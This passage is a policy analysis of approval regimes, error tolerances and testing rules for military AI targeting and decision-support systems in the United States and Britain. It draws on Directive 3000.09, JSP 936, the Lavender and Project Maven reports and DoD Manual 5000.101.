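
Senior reviewers approve a weapon and its intended use, but not each attack. A commander decides whether, when, where, against what and for how long to use the weapon, and must comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. The Congressional Research Service explains that human judgement in American policy means this kind of involvement in "how, when, where, and why" a force employs the weapon, and does not require manual control of it.

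Combatant commanders, who run American operations in a region or a field such as cyberspace, must go through senior review before using or modifying an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside its exemption. For example, a supervised gun that defends a base by shooting down drones would lose its exemption if its crew changed the settings so that it also picked out soldiers approaching the fence, because the exemption does not cover selecting people as targets.

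Because the directive covers only weapons, the vehicle-marking software could fall under three different regimes:

| Where the software runs | Status under Directive 3000.09 | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| On a headquarters computer, for an analyst | Not a weapon, so outside the directive | No |
| On an armed drone whose operator selects each target | Part of a semi-autonomous weapon | No, but the directive's rules on design and testing apply |
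| On a drone that attacks the vehicles it marks | Part of an autonomous weapon | Yes, twice |

The level of review depends on the type of system, so a system that endangers more people can receive less senior review. A headquarters aid that contributes to a hundred strikes a day could endanger more civilians than a handful of autonomous drones, yet only the drones would need review by the three senior officials. The aid would still need someone to accept its safety risks if its programme followed MIL-STD-882E.

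*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the AI-enabled "kill chain" as a weapon system in its own right. The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, and the software involved combines sensor feeds, selects targets and helps decide when to strike. The proposal would close the gap, but a broad version would overload reviewers with mapping tools and databases. A narrower rule could cover only software that nominates particular people or objects for attack, which would include the vehicle aid but not the map underneath it.

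### What changed in 2026

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy memo in January 2026 to speed up adoption. The memo encouraged the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. It contributed to a dispute over whether the administration had dropped the requirement for human judgement over the use of force.

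The requirement appears to have survived. A memo urging speed does not repeal a directive, and in March the Congressional Research Service still described the requirement as current policy. In June a defence official told NOTUS that humans would stay in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that an operator had always been in the loop under Directive 3000.09. This overstates what the directive requires, because officials can use the senior review to approve weapons that need no operator in the loop.

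The larger change came on 5 June, when President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It included a clause on what suppliers may do to their models, and it ordered the Pentagon to issue an updated Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. It also rescinded National Security Memorandum 25. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* notes that President Biden had signed that earlier memorandum in October 2024.

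The 90 days ran out on 3 September. No public report of a new directive had appeared by 5 December, though the Pentagon could have issued one without publicising it. By law the defence secretary must tell the congressional defence committees about any change within 30 days and explain the reasons, so legislators may see a new text before the public does. The latest public version is from 2023.

NSPM-11 does not name the officials who may accept residual risk. It criticizes "undue bureaucracy" under earlier administrations and promises to streamline deployment while keeping "rigorous oversight", so the new directive could favor either speed or oversight. Two other orders in NSPM-11 could matter as much as the directive. One calls for a policy, also within 90 days, on governing AI in national security systems, a category broad enough to include decision support. The other calls for a classified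 annex. If the annex contains approval rules, outsiders will not be able to check compliance with them.

Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official assigned to update the directive in 2022, told NOTUS that the possible changes did not worry him much, because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. He saw more value in a law that puts humans at the centre of decisions to use force. But an approver has to judge more than reliability. A drone that reliably attacks every vehicle of a certain shape could still be a poor choice for a town where farmers drive old army trucks.

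### What Congress may add

The Senate Armed Services Committee has drafted such a law as part of the defence authorisation act for 2027. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the draft would require the department to ensure that personnel exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" and that systems let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to keep lethal force under human authority (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*, 2026).

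Those two phrases set different requirements. Somebody has to exercise judgement before an attack, whereas a force can assign responsibility afterwards to a person who had no real chance to exercise it. A commander who signs for a system that produces targets faster than the staff can check them bears responsibility without having exercised judgement. The draft includes both, which is better than responsibility alone, but NOTUS points out that it does not describe what the judgement would consist of.

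The draft would go further than Directive 3000.09 by extending the requirement for appropriate human judgement to decision support, forbidding the military from using AI to plan attacks without it. It would also bar AI from deciding whether to launch a nuclear weapon, and require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and to share details of its safety testing with Congress. As a statute, it would be harder to undo than the directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite itself.

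None of this is binding yet. The committee reported its bill, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), on 15 June, and the House has its own version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *H. R. 8800*. The two chambers must agree on one text and the president must sign it. The contents were still open on 22 October, when the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was urging legislators to include robust safeguards. Presidents signed the last three defence acts in the second half of December, and provisions often change or disappear in the final negotiations.

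### The British route follows residual risk

In Britain the size of the remaining risk determines who approves an AI system, whether or not it is a weapon. Under JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence requires a team to give each use of AI an overall rating for ethical risk, a broad category that includes physical harm, discrimination and unlawful use. The team rates the residual risk by its impact and likelihood, and the rating determines the approver:

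| Rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or Severe | The Second Permanent Secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or ministers in exceptional cases |
| Major | A department-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments |
| Moderate or Minor | The command or other organisation that runs the project, which may delegate further |

A cheap project can therefore need a minister's decision, even if its budget alone would not require one. For risks rated Major or above, the team should also record why it chose AI over an existing technology and get agreement to that choice. The project still needs the existing safety and financial approvals.

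This is a more sensible way to handle decision support than a rule that applies only to weapons, but because the rating gives credit for safeguards, a team that is optimistic about its safeguards also lowers the level of the person who will review them. If the vehicle aid's developers assume that analysts catch 90% of false marks, the risk might be rated Moderate and stay within the command. At a 50% catch rate, it might be rated Major. Assuming 90% would then keep the case from a senior outsider who would be well placed to question that figure.

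The ministry partly guards against this by singling out AI used to apply force, and novel or contentious uses, for "special attention". Its central AI policy unit must see such projects when the risk is high enough to warrant ownership at the top of the department, but that condition also depends on a risk judgement. A firmer rule would send every system that nominates targets to the central unit before anyone had counted the safeguards as reducing its risk.

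When a system is handed over, the sending organisation's responsible AI senior officer must make sure that the receiving organisation has proper lines of accountability, and the receiving organisation's officer must accept the risk anew. American user concurrence has a similar purpose, but the acquisition official still accepts the risk, whereas the British rule requires the user's organisation to take it on. A command that receives the vehicle aid after desert trials would have to decide whether the risk is acceptable in its own district, with its own analysts.

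Acceptance can also end once a system is in operation. If the system behaves outside acceptable bounds, the organisation must take it out of use until someone at "the appropriate level" has reviewed it. Each organisation's board sends the Second Permanent Secretary an annual assurance statement. Some commands may not yet do all this, since the ministry treats much of JSP 936 as a goal.

### Legal review is a separate gate

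Lawyers must decide whether a weapon is lawful, which is a separate question from the one safety officials answer. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires its parties to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. This duty applies from the study and development of a weapon through to its adoption. Britain is a party to the treaty. The United States is not, but it reviews weapons under its own rules. Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review whenever a service plans to acquire or modify an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, even if the weapon does not go through the senior review.

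No official can accept a weapon's illegality as if it were a residual risk, even if the weapon is safe. A 1995 protocol bans lasers designed to blind soldiers permanently, including one that works perfectly and never injures its own crew. But if a lawful artillery shell carried a High risk of exploding in the barrel, an official with enough authority could accept that risk.

With AI the two questions share some evidence, because a lawyer needs to know whether the weapon can distinguish military targets from civilian ones in the places where the force will use it. If the vehicle-marking software ran on a drone that attacks every vehicle the software marks, the drone would attack 198 civilian vehicles for every 90 military ones in the district where only 1% of vehicles are military, despite a false-positive rate of 2%. A legal reviewer who knew the false-positive rate but not the share of vehicles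 that are military could badly misjudge the weapon.

Article 36 does not say who must carry out the review or how, and states do not have to publish the result. Whether it covers decision-support software is also unsettled, since a government may hold that software which only recommends targets is not a weapon, means or method of warfare. The Ministry of Defence avoids part of this problem by requiring legal advice at the start of every AI project and at later stages where relevant.

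### When an ally built the system

An American official accepts a system's risk for American forces using it in specified conditions, so a British commander who borrows the system cannot rely on that decision. Under JSP 936, the responsible AI senior officer must be satisfied, directly or through delegates, that foreign-built AI and data meet British policy. The rule applies even if British teams will train the model further, and it calls for a statement of ethical assurance.

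The duty is weaker when Britain shares its own AI with a partner. The officer "should" be satisfied, as far as possible, that the partner's use would be in line with British policy. Some difference between the two duties is reasonable, because a government has limited control over what an ally does. The weaker duty is still regrettable, because the country that built the system usually knows most about where it fails. American foreign sales go through technology security and disclosure reviews, which concern what the United States is willing to release rather than how well the system will work for the buyer.

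The ally's measurements are more useful to the commander than its approval. If the Americans share the vehicle aid's recall, false-positive rate and test conditions, a British team can use its own base rate to calculate the precision to expect. The error rates should carry over reasonably well if the cameras, terrain and vehicles are similar, but the 90% catch rate probably won't, because it reflects the American analysts' training and workloads.

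Sometimes an ally keeps the details of a system secret. When teams cannot have full visibility, the Ministry of Defence asks them to find another way to understand the system well enough. One practical way is to run it on British footage of vehicles whose identity is already known. Testing it on a few thousand vehicles would show how often it is wrong on that footage, though not how the model works.

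The case is harder when the ally shares only the output, such as a list of suspected military vehicles. British products made with AI must be clearly labelled as such, and for high-risk products the person who owns the risk of the resulting decision should have access to information on how developers built and assured the AI. An ally's list may come without the label or the information. It is prudent to treat each entry as a tip that other sources must confirm, but this takes time a coalition may not think it has.

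Common standards could help allies avoid some duplicate work, provided that certificates state the conditions of the tests. A NATO review board was developing a certification standard for responsible AI when the ministry issued JSP 936 in November 2024. Broad political commitments are less useful here. The Congressional Research Service counts 58 states that had endorsed an American-sponsored declaration on responsible military AI by November 2024, but a commander can't learn a particular system's error rate from an endorsement.

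### Central approval or delegation?

Delegating decisions about risk can hide the total risk. Suppose 500 unit commanders each accept a vehicle aid with a 2% chance of causing a wrong strike over its life. Each decision looks modest, but the force should expect ten wrong strikes, and nobody has accepted that total. An official who approves the whole fleet has to consider that total, and also answers more directly to ministers or Congress when the strikes happen.

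The obvious drawback of central approval is delay. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a corrected memo, issued in November 2026, that aims to reform the historically lengthy approvals for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons. A base that waits months for a defence against drones is at risk in the meantime, and the risk matrix for the new weapon does not include that risk. But many counter-drone weapons defend occupied bases or ships by shooting at objects, so Directive 3000.09 already exempts them from senior review if an operator supervises them. The Pentagon could speed up their approval without changing the review of weapons that search for targets.

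Software updates make the delay worse. Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that a policy on AI could be out of date within six months, and developers may retrain a model several times in that period. Three of the Pentagon's most senior officials cannot study every version. Under the directive, they review only substantial changes, but the weapon's owners first judge which changes are substantial.

A high threshold also gives programmes a reason to stay just below it. An American programme can avoid senior review by fielding its weapon as semi-autonomous, and a British one can keep its approval in-house by rating its residual risk as Moderate. Either choice may be honest, and keeping an operator in control can make a weapon safer. Somebody outside the programme still needs to check these classifications, particularly since compliance at lower levels is uneven. Eisner reported in *The Pentagon's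 guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that officials told a congressional watchdog the Pentagon's AI projects do not always closely follow its own guidelines.

It is better to divide the decision between central officials and commanders. Central officials are best placed to accept the total risk, to set limits on locations, target types and software versions, and to require a minimum number of trained reviewers. Commanders know the weather, the traffic and the state of their staff, so they should be free to decide within those limits but should need central approval to cross one. Directive 3000.09 comes fairly close to this for autonomous weapons. The United States has no public equivalent for decision-support systems, although their errors can also kill people.

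The Pentagon's planned Autonomous Warfare Command will test the separation between buyer and user. Vincent reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) that the command is meant to bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters and to start operating by 1 October 2027. Its planners want to discuss acquisition powers with Congress by the end of December 2026. They write in their memo that if Congress does not legislate, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". If the command both buys autonomous weapons and represents their users, the official who accepts a Serious risk and the user representative who must agree to it could work for the same commander and face the same deadline.

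## How much error and civilian harm has been accepted?

Armed forces rarely publish the error rate they would tolerate in an AI system that helps to choose targets. Most public figures come from journalists, interviews with officers and a few tests, and people often confuse error rates, wrongful strikes and collateral damage. An error rate measures how often a model is wrong, for instance the share of vehicles it marks as military that are civilian. A wrongful strike is an attack on a person or object that the force would have left alone had it known what the target was. Collateral damage is the civilian harm that comes with a strike on a correct target.

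A model's error leads to a wrongful strike only if later checks miss it and somebody attacks. In the hypothetical vehicle example, 190 false marks led to an expected 0.019 wrongful strikes. A strike can also be wrongful after a correct identification, for example if a fighter has given his tracked phone to his brother. Even when a force identifies a fighter correctly, its strike can kill the ten people who live in his house.

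Suppose a force bombs 1,000 houses, each to kill one suspected fighter. One suspect in ten is a civilian, and each bomb also kills five civilian bystanders. The strikes kill 5,000 bystanders and 100 misidentified suspects, for a total of 5,100 civilians. If a better model halved the error rate and the force cancelled the 50 mistaken strikes, 300 fewer civilians would die. If the force instead used the spare bombs on 50 real fighters in similar houses, only 50 fewer would die. If it chose smaller bombs or emptier houses, so that each strike killed four bystanders instead of five, 1,000 fewer would die.

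### Why the law sets no error rate

The two most relevant duties in the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions are precaution and proportionality. Precaution requires planners to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, to choose weapons and tactics that minimise civilian harm, and to call off an attack if the target turns out to be civilian. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The United States is not a party to the Protocol but accepts a rule of proportionality as binding. According to an article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional journal, American, British and NATO policies describe human control differently but use the same legal test, which is what a reasonable commander would have done.

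Neither duty sets a numerical limit. The value of destroying a command post can't be measured in the same units as the lives of the family next door, and the balance between them changes from one attack to the next. What is feasible also changes, because a headquarters planning next week's strike can check far more than a platoon under fire. A reasonable mistake is not necessarily a violation, so the law does not require an error rate of zero. But a commander may not justify attacking someone he knows to be a civilian by pointing out that the other nine people on the list are fighters, and the protocol requires him to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt.

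A measured error rate still helps a commander judge how much doubt there is. After the analyst's review, about 96% of the vehicle aid's remaining marks in the first district were real military vehicles, compared with only 82% in the second, though the marks look identical on the screen. If checking the video again takes a minute and would catch half of the remaining errors, a commander with an hour to spare will struggle to argue that the check was not feasible.

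### How planners estimate civilian harm

Planners forecast the harm from a strike through collateral damage estimation. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff described the American method in a 2009 instruction, *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology*, though later versions may differ. Planners confirm the target and look for protected places nearby, such as hospitals. They check whether the nearest civilian building is within the radius where the weapon could do harm. If it is, they consider other weapons, fuses or angles of attack. If none of these keeps the building outside the radius, they estimate casualties.

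The civilian casualty estimate combines the floor area affected, the number of people likely to be there at that hour, and the share of them the weapon would kill or badly hurt. In an invented example, a bomb affects 500 square metres, with two people per 100 square metres at night. If it would kill or badly hurt half of those ten people, the estimate is five. Striking when half the residents are out would halve the estimate.

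Commanders set a limit, the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, above which a strike needs approval from someone more senior. General Peter Gersten, a deputy commander in the American-led war against Islamic State, gave examples in a 2021 interview quoted in +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024). The value might be 30 for Osama bin Laden but was typically zero for a low-level commander. To carry out a strike expected to kill 15 civilians, Gersten needed special permission from the head of Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East.

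The 2009 method assumes that planners have identified the target correctly. If the vehicle aid marks a crowded bus on an empty road as a troop carrier, the collateral damage estimate could be zero, even though everyone on the bus is a civilian. A low estimate therefore cannot make up for an unreliable identification. The method also leaves out weapon malfunctions and passers-by nobody knew about.

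### Lavender

The most detailed public account of accepted error concerns an Israeli system called Lavender. +972 Magazine and the Hebrew outlet Local Call interviewed six unnamed intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war. The officers said Lavender learned from data about known militants, then scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. At its peak, it marked about 37,000 people as possible targets.

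According to these officers, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred marked people by hand about two weeks into the war. They found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas, and the army then approved wide use of the list. One officer said that mistakes "were treated statistically." For junior suspects, officers no longer had to examine the underlying intelligence and only briefly checked that the target was male.

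The 90% figure is a precision, the share of marked people who were marked correctly, and a system with that precision can also have a very low false-positive rate. If one mark in ten was wrong across the whole list, Lavender wrongly marked 3,700 people. Gaza had about 2.3 million residents, so that would be roughly one civilian in 600. A developer could then truthfully advertise a false-positive rate below 0.2%, even though a tenth of the people on the list were there by mistake.

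A random sample of 300 would put the true precision between about 87% and 93%. The threshold is a bigger weakness than the sample size, because a check at one threshold does not give the error rate at another. A senior officer told +972 Magazine that on days when targets ran short, the army attacked people with lower scores, and the system then began to include police officers and civil defence workers.

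The 90% figure also depends on what the checkers counted as correct. Another source said the training data included employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. If the checkers used an equally loose definition of a Hamas operative, the 90% they counted as correct included civilians.

A list with 3,700 errors also does not mean 3,700 wrongful strikes, because the army did not attack everyone on it. The officers' accounts are also hard to reconcile on timing. One said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, so it would have been ending at about the time the others say the army approved the list.

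The army rejects the account. Its statement, published by The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible to attack. The army denied using AI to predict whether a person is a terrorist. It said that analysts must verify every target independently and that commanders weigh the expected harm against the military advantage for each one.

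The denial that prediction is used is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by the head of an Israeli military data science centre, of which +972 Magazine obtained footage. The officer described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants, ranks them and applies a threshold. He also insisted that people make the decisions. The lecture is good evidence that such a tool existed, but the claims about a 10% error rate and analysts no longer checking still depend on the unnamed officers' accounts.

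Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) found that four of the Israeli tools relied on faulty data and rough approximations, which put Israeli forces at risk of breaking the laws of war. RUSI, a London think tank, judged in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that the army had used AI more for speed than for accuracy.

### The casualty allowances in Gaza

The evidence for higher casualty limits is stronger because separate reporting supports it. +972 Magazine's sources said that officers could kill up to 15 or 20 civilians along with each junior militant. One recalled that the limit fell to five after the first week and then rose again. Reuters' *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war* summarised a December 2024 New York Times investigation, which found that mid-ranking officers had received authority to strike a wide range of targets where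 up to 20 civilians risked being killed.

Country News' *Israel loosened rules at start of Gaza war* reports that the newspaper had interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, at least 25 of whom had helped select and vet targets. The military acknowledged its rules had changed after 7 October but maintained its methods were lawful.

| Target | Civilian casualty level | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
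| Low-level Islamic State commander | Typically 0 | Gersten, on the record |
| Osama bin Laden | 30 | Gersten, on the record |
| Junior militant in Gaza | Up to 15 or 20, at times 5 | Unnamed officers, in +972 Magazine |
| Wide range of targets in Gaza | Up to 20 | New York Times interviews, reported by Reuters |
| Senior Hamas commander | More than 100 on several occasions | Unnamed officers, in +972 Magazine |

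These figures are limits on the deaths officers could authorise, and the number of people who die can differ greatly from them. One officer said that the army authorised about 300 civilian deaths to kill the Hamas commander Ayman Nofal. A resident remembered rescuers pulling out about 50 bodies on the first of five days of digging. Estimates can also be too low. JTA's *IDF loosened rules of engagement after Oct. 7* reports that the New York Times found the army relying on contested methods to assess the risk to civilians. Such methods would make any limit less dependable.

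Counting deaths after a strike avoids that problem. Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* refers to 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people. The total does not show which strikes involved AI or how many deaths the planners had expected.

An allowance for civilian deaths cannot replace the proportionality judgement. Twenty deaths may be excessive if the target is a junior fighter who poses little threat, while a strike expected to kill 21 civilians may be lawful if it stops a much deadlier attack. If the army applied one number to every junior suspect, as the unnamed officers allege, nobody weighed the advantage of killing each suspect. The army says it assessed each target individually.

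### Project Maven's published accuracy

The figures for the Pentagon's Project Maven are older, concern objects more than people, and appear to contradict one another. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reported that a week into its first combat trials, the software identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy. But *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on the project, says that more than half of Maven's early detections were wrong.

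If a drone films 100 real vehicles and the software finds 80 of them, somebody may report 80% accuracy, even if the software also marks 100 rocks and sheds as vehicles. In that case, 100 of its 180 detections, or 56%, are wrong.

In a later comparison, Maven identified objects successfully about 60% of the time, while human analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps managed 84%, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*. The figures, from a 2024 Bloomberg report, resemble recall more than precision, so they give little idea of how often the analysts or the software raised false alarms.

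*Point, click, destroy*, an article that draws on an account of the programme, reports that Maven was still producing ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after it arrived in Ukraine. A search of 100 square kilometres would then produce 1,000 false detections, which might be manageable if the area contained 5,000 real vehicles but hopeless if it contained only 20.

None of these figures is a reliable measure of Maven's current accuracy, since computer vision has improved and the models have changed. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery and runs much of the programme, wants its models to "meet or exceed" human performance, according to its *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*. MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* reports that the agency has accredited a Maven model under formal evaluation criteria. Accreditation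 means the model met those criteria, but without knowing the pass mark, outsiders cannot tell how many errors the agency accepted.

CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of drone attacks from about 10–20% to 70–80%. An attack counts as successful if the drone reaches and engages its target, even if that target was misidentified, so these rates don't measure targeting errors or civilian harm.

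### The 2026 Iran campaign

In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026), Manson told Hendrix that Central Command had publicly claimed to have hit more than 12,000 targets in Iran by early April 2026, including 1,000 in the first 24 hours. The command also confirmed that it was using several AI tools, which it did not name, and said that they cut some processes from days or hours to seconds. Manson reported that it was using Maven Smart System, running both computer vision and Anthropic's Claude, but cautioned that the number of targets was not necessarily due to AI.

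Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants Congress to regulate military AI, writes that the operations have "produced documented targeting errors". It cites a letter of 11 March in which Democratic senators questioned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the bombing of a school and other civilian casualties. The letter is evidence that legislators were worried about the strikes, but it is not an official finding that AI caused the casualties.

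To show that AI contributed to the school bombing, investigators would have to find out whether software nominated the building or supplied the information behind the strike, and whether that information was wrong. They would also have to rule out other causes, such as planners taking the location from an old human-made list or the weapon missing a correct target nearby. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes a user selecting a detected target, comparing the available weapons and ordering the strike, so an error could enter at any of these steps. Fixing the model would help in only some of these cases.

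### Is it enough to match human performance?

One possible standard is that an AI system should make no more errors than people already do. The Ministry of Defence includes a version of this in JSP 936. When AI replaces or supplements an existing method, teams must consider whether the old performance targets are still acceptable. If they are, it "may be appropriate" to show that the AI is "Globally At Least Equivalent". The ministry gives the example of route planning, where the risk of failure should be no greater than when people planned the routes.

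The wording resembles a principle from French railway safety that requires a new transport system to be at least as safe overall as the one it replaces. The principle allows a system to be worse in some respects if it is better in others. The ministry also accepts that some systems can tolerate individual wrong outputs if the overall result is acceptable, and warns that refusing to do so could waste the benefits of AI.

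This is a sensible starting point, because demanding perfection from software while accepting tired analysts would lead to avoidable deaths. One Maven team member went further and told Manson that "the machine can't be worse than a human", but the 60% and 84% figures show that it can. The comparison also depends on the human, since a system might outperform an analyst at the end of a night shift but do worse than the same analyst after a rest. A model that makes fewer mistakes than people overall is still a poor replacement for them if it regularly confuses school buses with troop carriers.

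The larger problem with parity is scale. Suppose analysts working alone nominate 50 targets a day and are wrong about 10% of them. An AI system halves the error rate, and the force attacks every target nominated:

| Method | Targets a day | Share wrong | Wrongful strikes a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts alone | 50 | 10% | 5 |
| AI, same pace | 50 | 5% | 2.5 |
| AI, twice the pace | 100 | 5% | 5 |
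| AI, six times the pace | 300 | 5% | 15 |

The system passes a parity test in every row, but in the last one it triples the number of wrongful strikes. If $N_1$ and $e_1$ are the old number of targets and error rate, and $N_2$ and $e_2$ the new ones, wrongful strikes increase whenever

$$\frac{N_2}{N_1} > \frac{e_1}{e_2}$$

Collateral damage also grows with the number of strikes. If each strike on a correct target kills one bystander, these deaths rise from 45 a day in the first row to 285 in the last, and a more accurate model would not prevent them.

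Kraus reports that the 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to pass Ukraine 70 targets on some days and 267 on its busiest. To keep the number of wrong targets constant across such an increase, the error rate would have to fall by almost three-quarters, for example from 10% to 2.6%. If just 1% of 12,000 strikes hit the wrong thing, the total would be 120. The 1% is an assumption, because the number of mistaken strikes can't be determined from the command's target count.

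Faster targeting does not necessarily lead to more mistaken strikes. If an enemy has 1,000 vehicles and the force intends to destroy them all, AI may only make the same strikes happen sooner. With a lower error rate, fewer of them would go wrong in total, and a shorter war might spare many other people. This no longer holds if faster targeting leads the force to widen its target list. Kraus raises this possibility, and the reported lowering of Lavender's threshold is an alleged example.

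Even with a fixed list, the base rate falls as the force destroys targets. If it destroys 400 of the 500 military vehicles in the vehicle aid's first district, the aid's precision there falls from 70% to 32%, much as it did when the unit moved. A parity test from the first week of a campaign may therefore be out of date by the fourth week.

### The cost of waiting

People who want faster adoption argue that delay also causes deaths. During the withdrawal from Kabul in 2021, an American drone strike that did not use Maven killed ten civilians. According to Kraus, a member of the Maven team later wrote that the civilians would have lived if Google's resistance had not delayed the project. Google had declined to renew its Maven contract after employees protested.

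Delay does cause harm, and a safety process that counts only the new system's errors will miss it. But the Kabul strike is weak evidence for the argument. The strike team had mistaken an aid worker's car for a bomber's. Software that labels people and vehicles might have detected the children nearby, but it would not necessarily have identified the driver. A Google engineer who opposed the contract complained that people always say AI will save lives and "don't really specify how". Kraus thinks it is easy enough to name ways, such as spotting civilians whom people miss, but considers the overall effect on civilian deaths unclear.

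Suppose a new aid has a 60% chance of preventing two wrongful strikes a month and a 40% chance of causing three more. Fielding it now would make no difference on average, because the expected gain and loss are both 1.2 strikes a month. A one-month test that reliably told the two cases apart would be well worth the wait. If the chance of a benefit were 95%, waiting for the same test would lead to more deaths that month, and the result would be less likely to change the decision. The test could still be worthwhile in a long war, because a bad system might otherwise stay in use for years.

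### Are the thresholds weaker than for older systems?

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West (2025) argue that military AI is not being held to the standards that other dangerous technologies must meet. Risk analysts developed risk thresholds for nuclear systems during the Cold War, and these thresholds came to apply to safety-critical and defence systems. No comparable public process has settled how much risk to human life is acceptable for AI. Khlaaf and West contend that AI companies and safety organisations have instead substituted their own looser terms and methods, and have used talk of an arms race to justify faster adoption. Khlaaf and West want general-purpose models used in defence to meet the established thresholds.

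Error rates in military AI can be far higher than those accepted in civil aviation. Aviation regulators expect catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. The supervised vehicle aid's 0.019 expected wrong strikes is about 19,000 times even the one-in-a-million level for "Improbable" in MIL-STD-882E. No airline could operate with an error rate like the 10% reported for Lavender, although that figure is a share of the people it marked and cannot be placed on the same scale.

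The comparison is less fair for target identification than for something like a missile's safety catch. Human analysts have never identified vehicles with an error rate as low as one in a million, and older weapons such as the Patriot air-defence system also depended on fallible identification. Applied literally, the nuclear threshold would forbid most strikes, with or without AI. Khlaaf and West are more convincing on who sets the threshold and how much evidence a developer must produce. An army that accepts a 5% error rate because war is uncertain can still demand proof of that rate and refuse to let the supplier redefine what counts as an error.

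### Fixed limits

Some proposals set a limit in advance instead of comparing systems with people. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, with waivers for commanders and an exclusion for urgent defence. The Cove's article suggests that units require a second person to authorise AI-recommended strikes above a set level of expected civilian harm. Both rules are easy to check, but they govern procedure, so a force could follow them and still make any number of mistakes.

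A maximum error rate limits mistakes more directly than parity does, but both allow more wrongful strikes as the total number of strikes grows. A limit on the number of wrongful strikes avoids this problem, and it brings a faster system up for review sooner. Suppose an official accepts a system on condition that it comes back for review after ten wrongful strikes. At a 5% error rate, the force would reach that limit after about 200 strikes, which would take four days at 50 strikes a day and less than one day at 300.

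The limit would be hard to apply because it depends on counting mistakes. A force that never investigates where its bombs landed will record none, so the limit would need to come with a duty to examine at least a random sample of strikes. Commanders might also be slow to record a mistake that could lose them a useful system, which is a reason to have somebody outside their unit do the counting.

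## What can testing before deployment show?

A limit on errors is of little use unless someone can check, before a unit relies on a system, that the system is likely to stay within the limit. American programmes check in two stages. In developmental testing, engineers and government testers look for faults and check whether the system meets its specification (verification). In operational testing, an independent test organisation has typical users try the system in realistic conditions to see whether it does what they need (validation).

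The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect on 9 December 2024, contains the main American rules on operational testing of AI. It applies to any AI-enabled system that the department acquires, so it covers decision aids as well as weapons. It focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples that people have labelled, as the invented vehicle aid does. It excludes reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and generative AI, which includes large language models. The department says it will update the manual when test procedures for these types mature.

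In July 2026, the official publications list of the Department of War (the newer name for the Department of Defense), *DoW Manuals & Publications*, still showed the 2024 text with no changes. A revision may be coming, because officials told GAO, Congress's audit office, in March 2026 that they planned to revise the Pentagon's general test policies by the end of the year. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) had found that those policies fell short of leading commercial practice, for example in how early they involve testers.

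### Four sets of data

Under the manual, a programme must keep four sets of data apart:

| Data set | What it is for | Do the developers have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Teaching the model | Yes |
| Validation | Checking how well the model is learning and tuning its settings | Yes |
| Test | Measuring the finished model | Yes, they share it with the testers |
| Independent test | Measuring how the model is likely to perform in operations | No |

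"Validation set" is a machine-learning term and has little to do with validation by users. The independent set must not contain any item from the other three sets. It must represent real operations, include unfamiliar conditions and allow for faulty inputs. The testers hold it back with the help of a "trusted agent", whom they and the programme manager appoint jointly.

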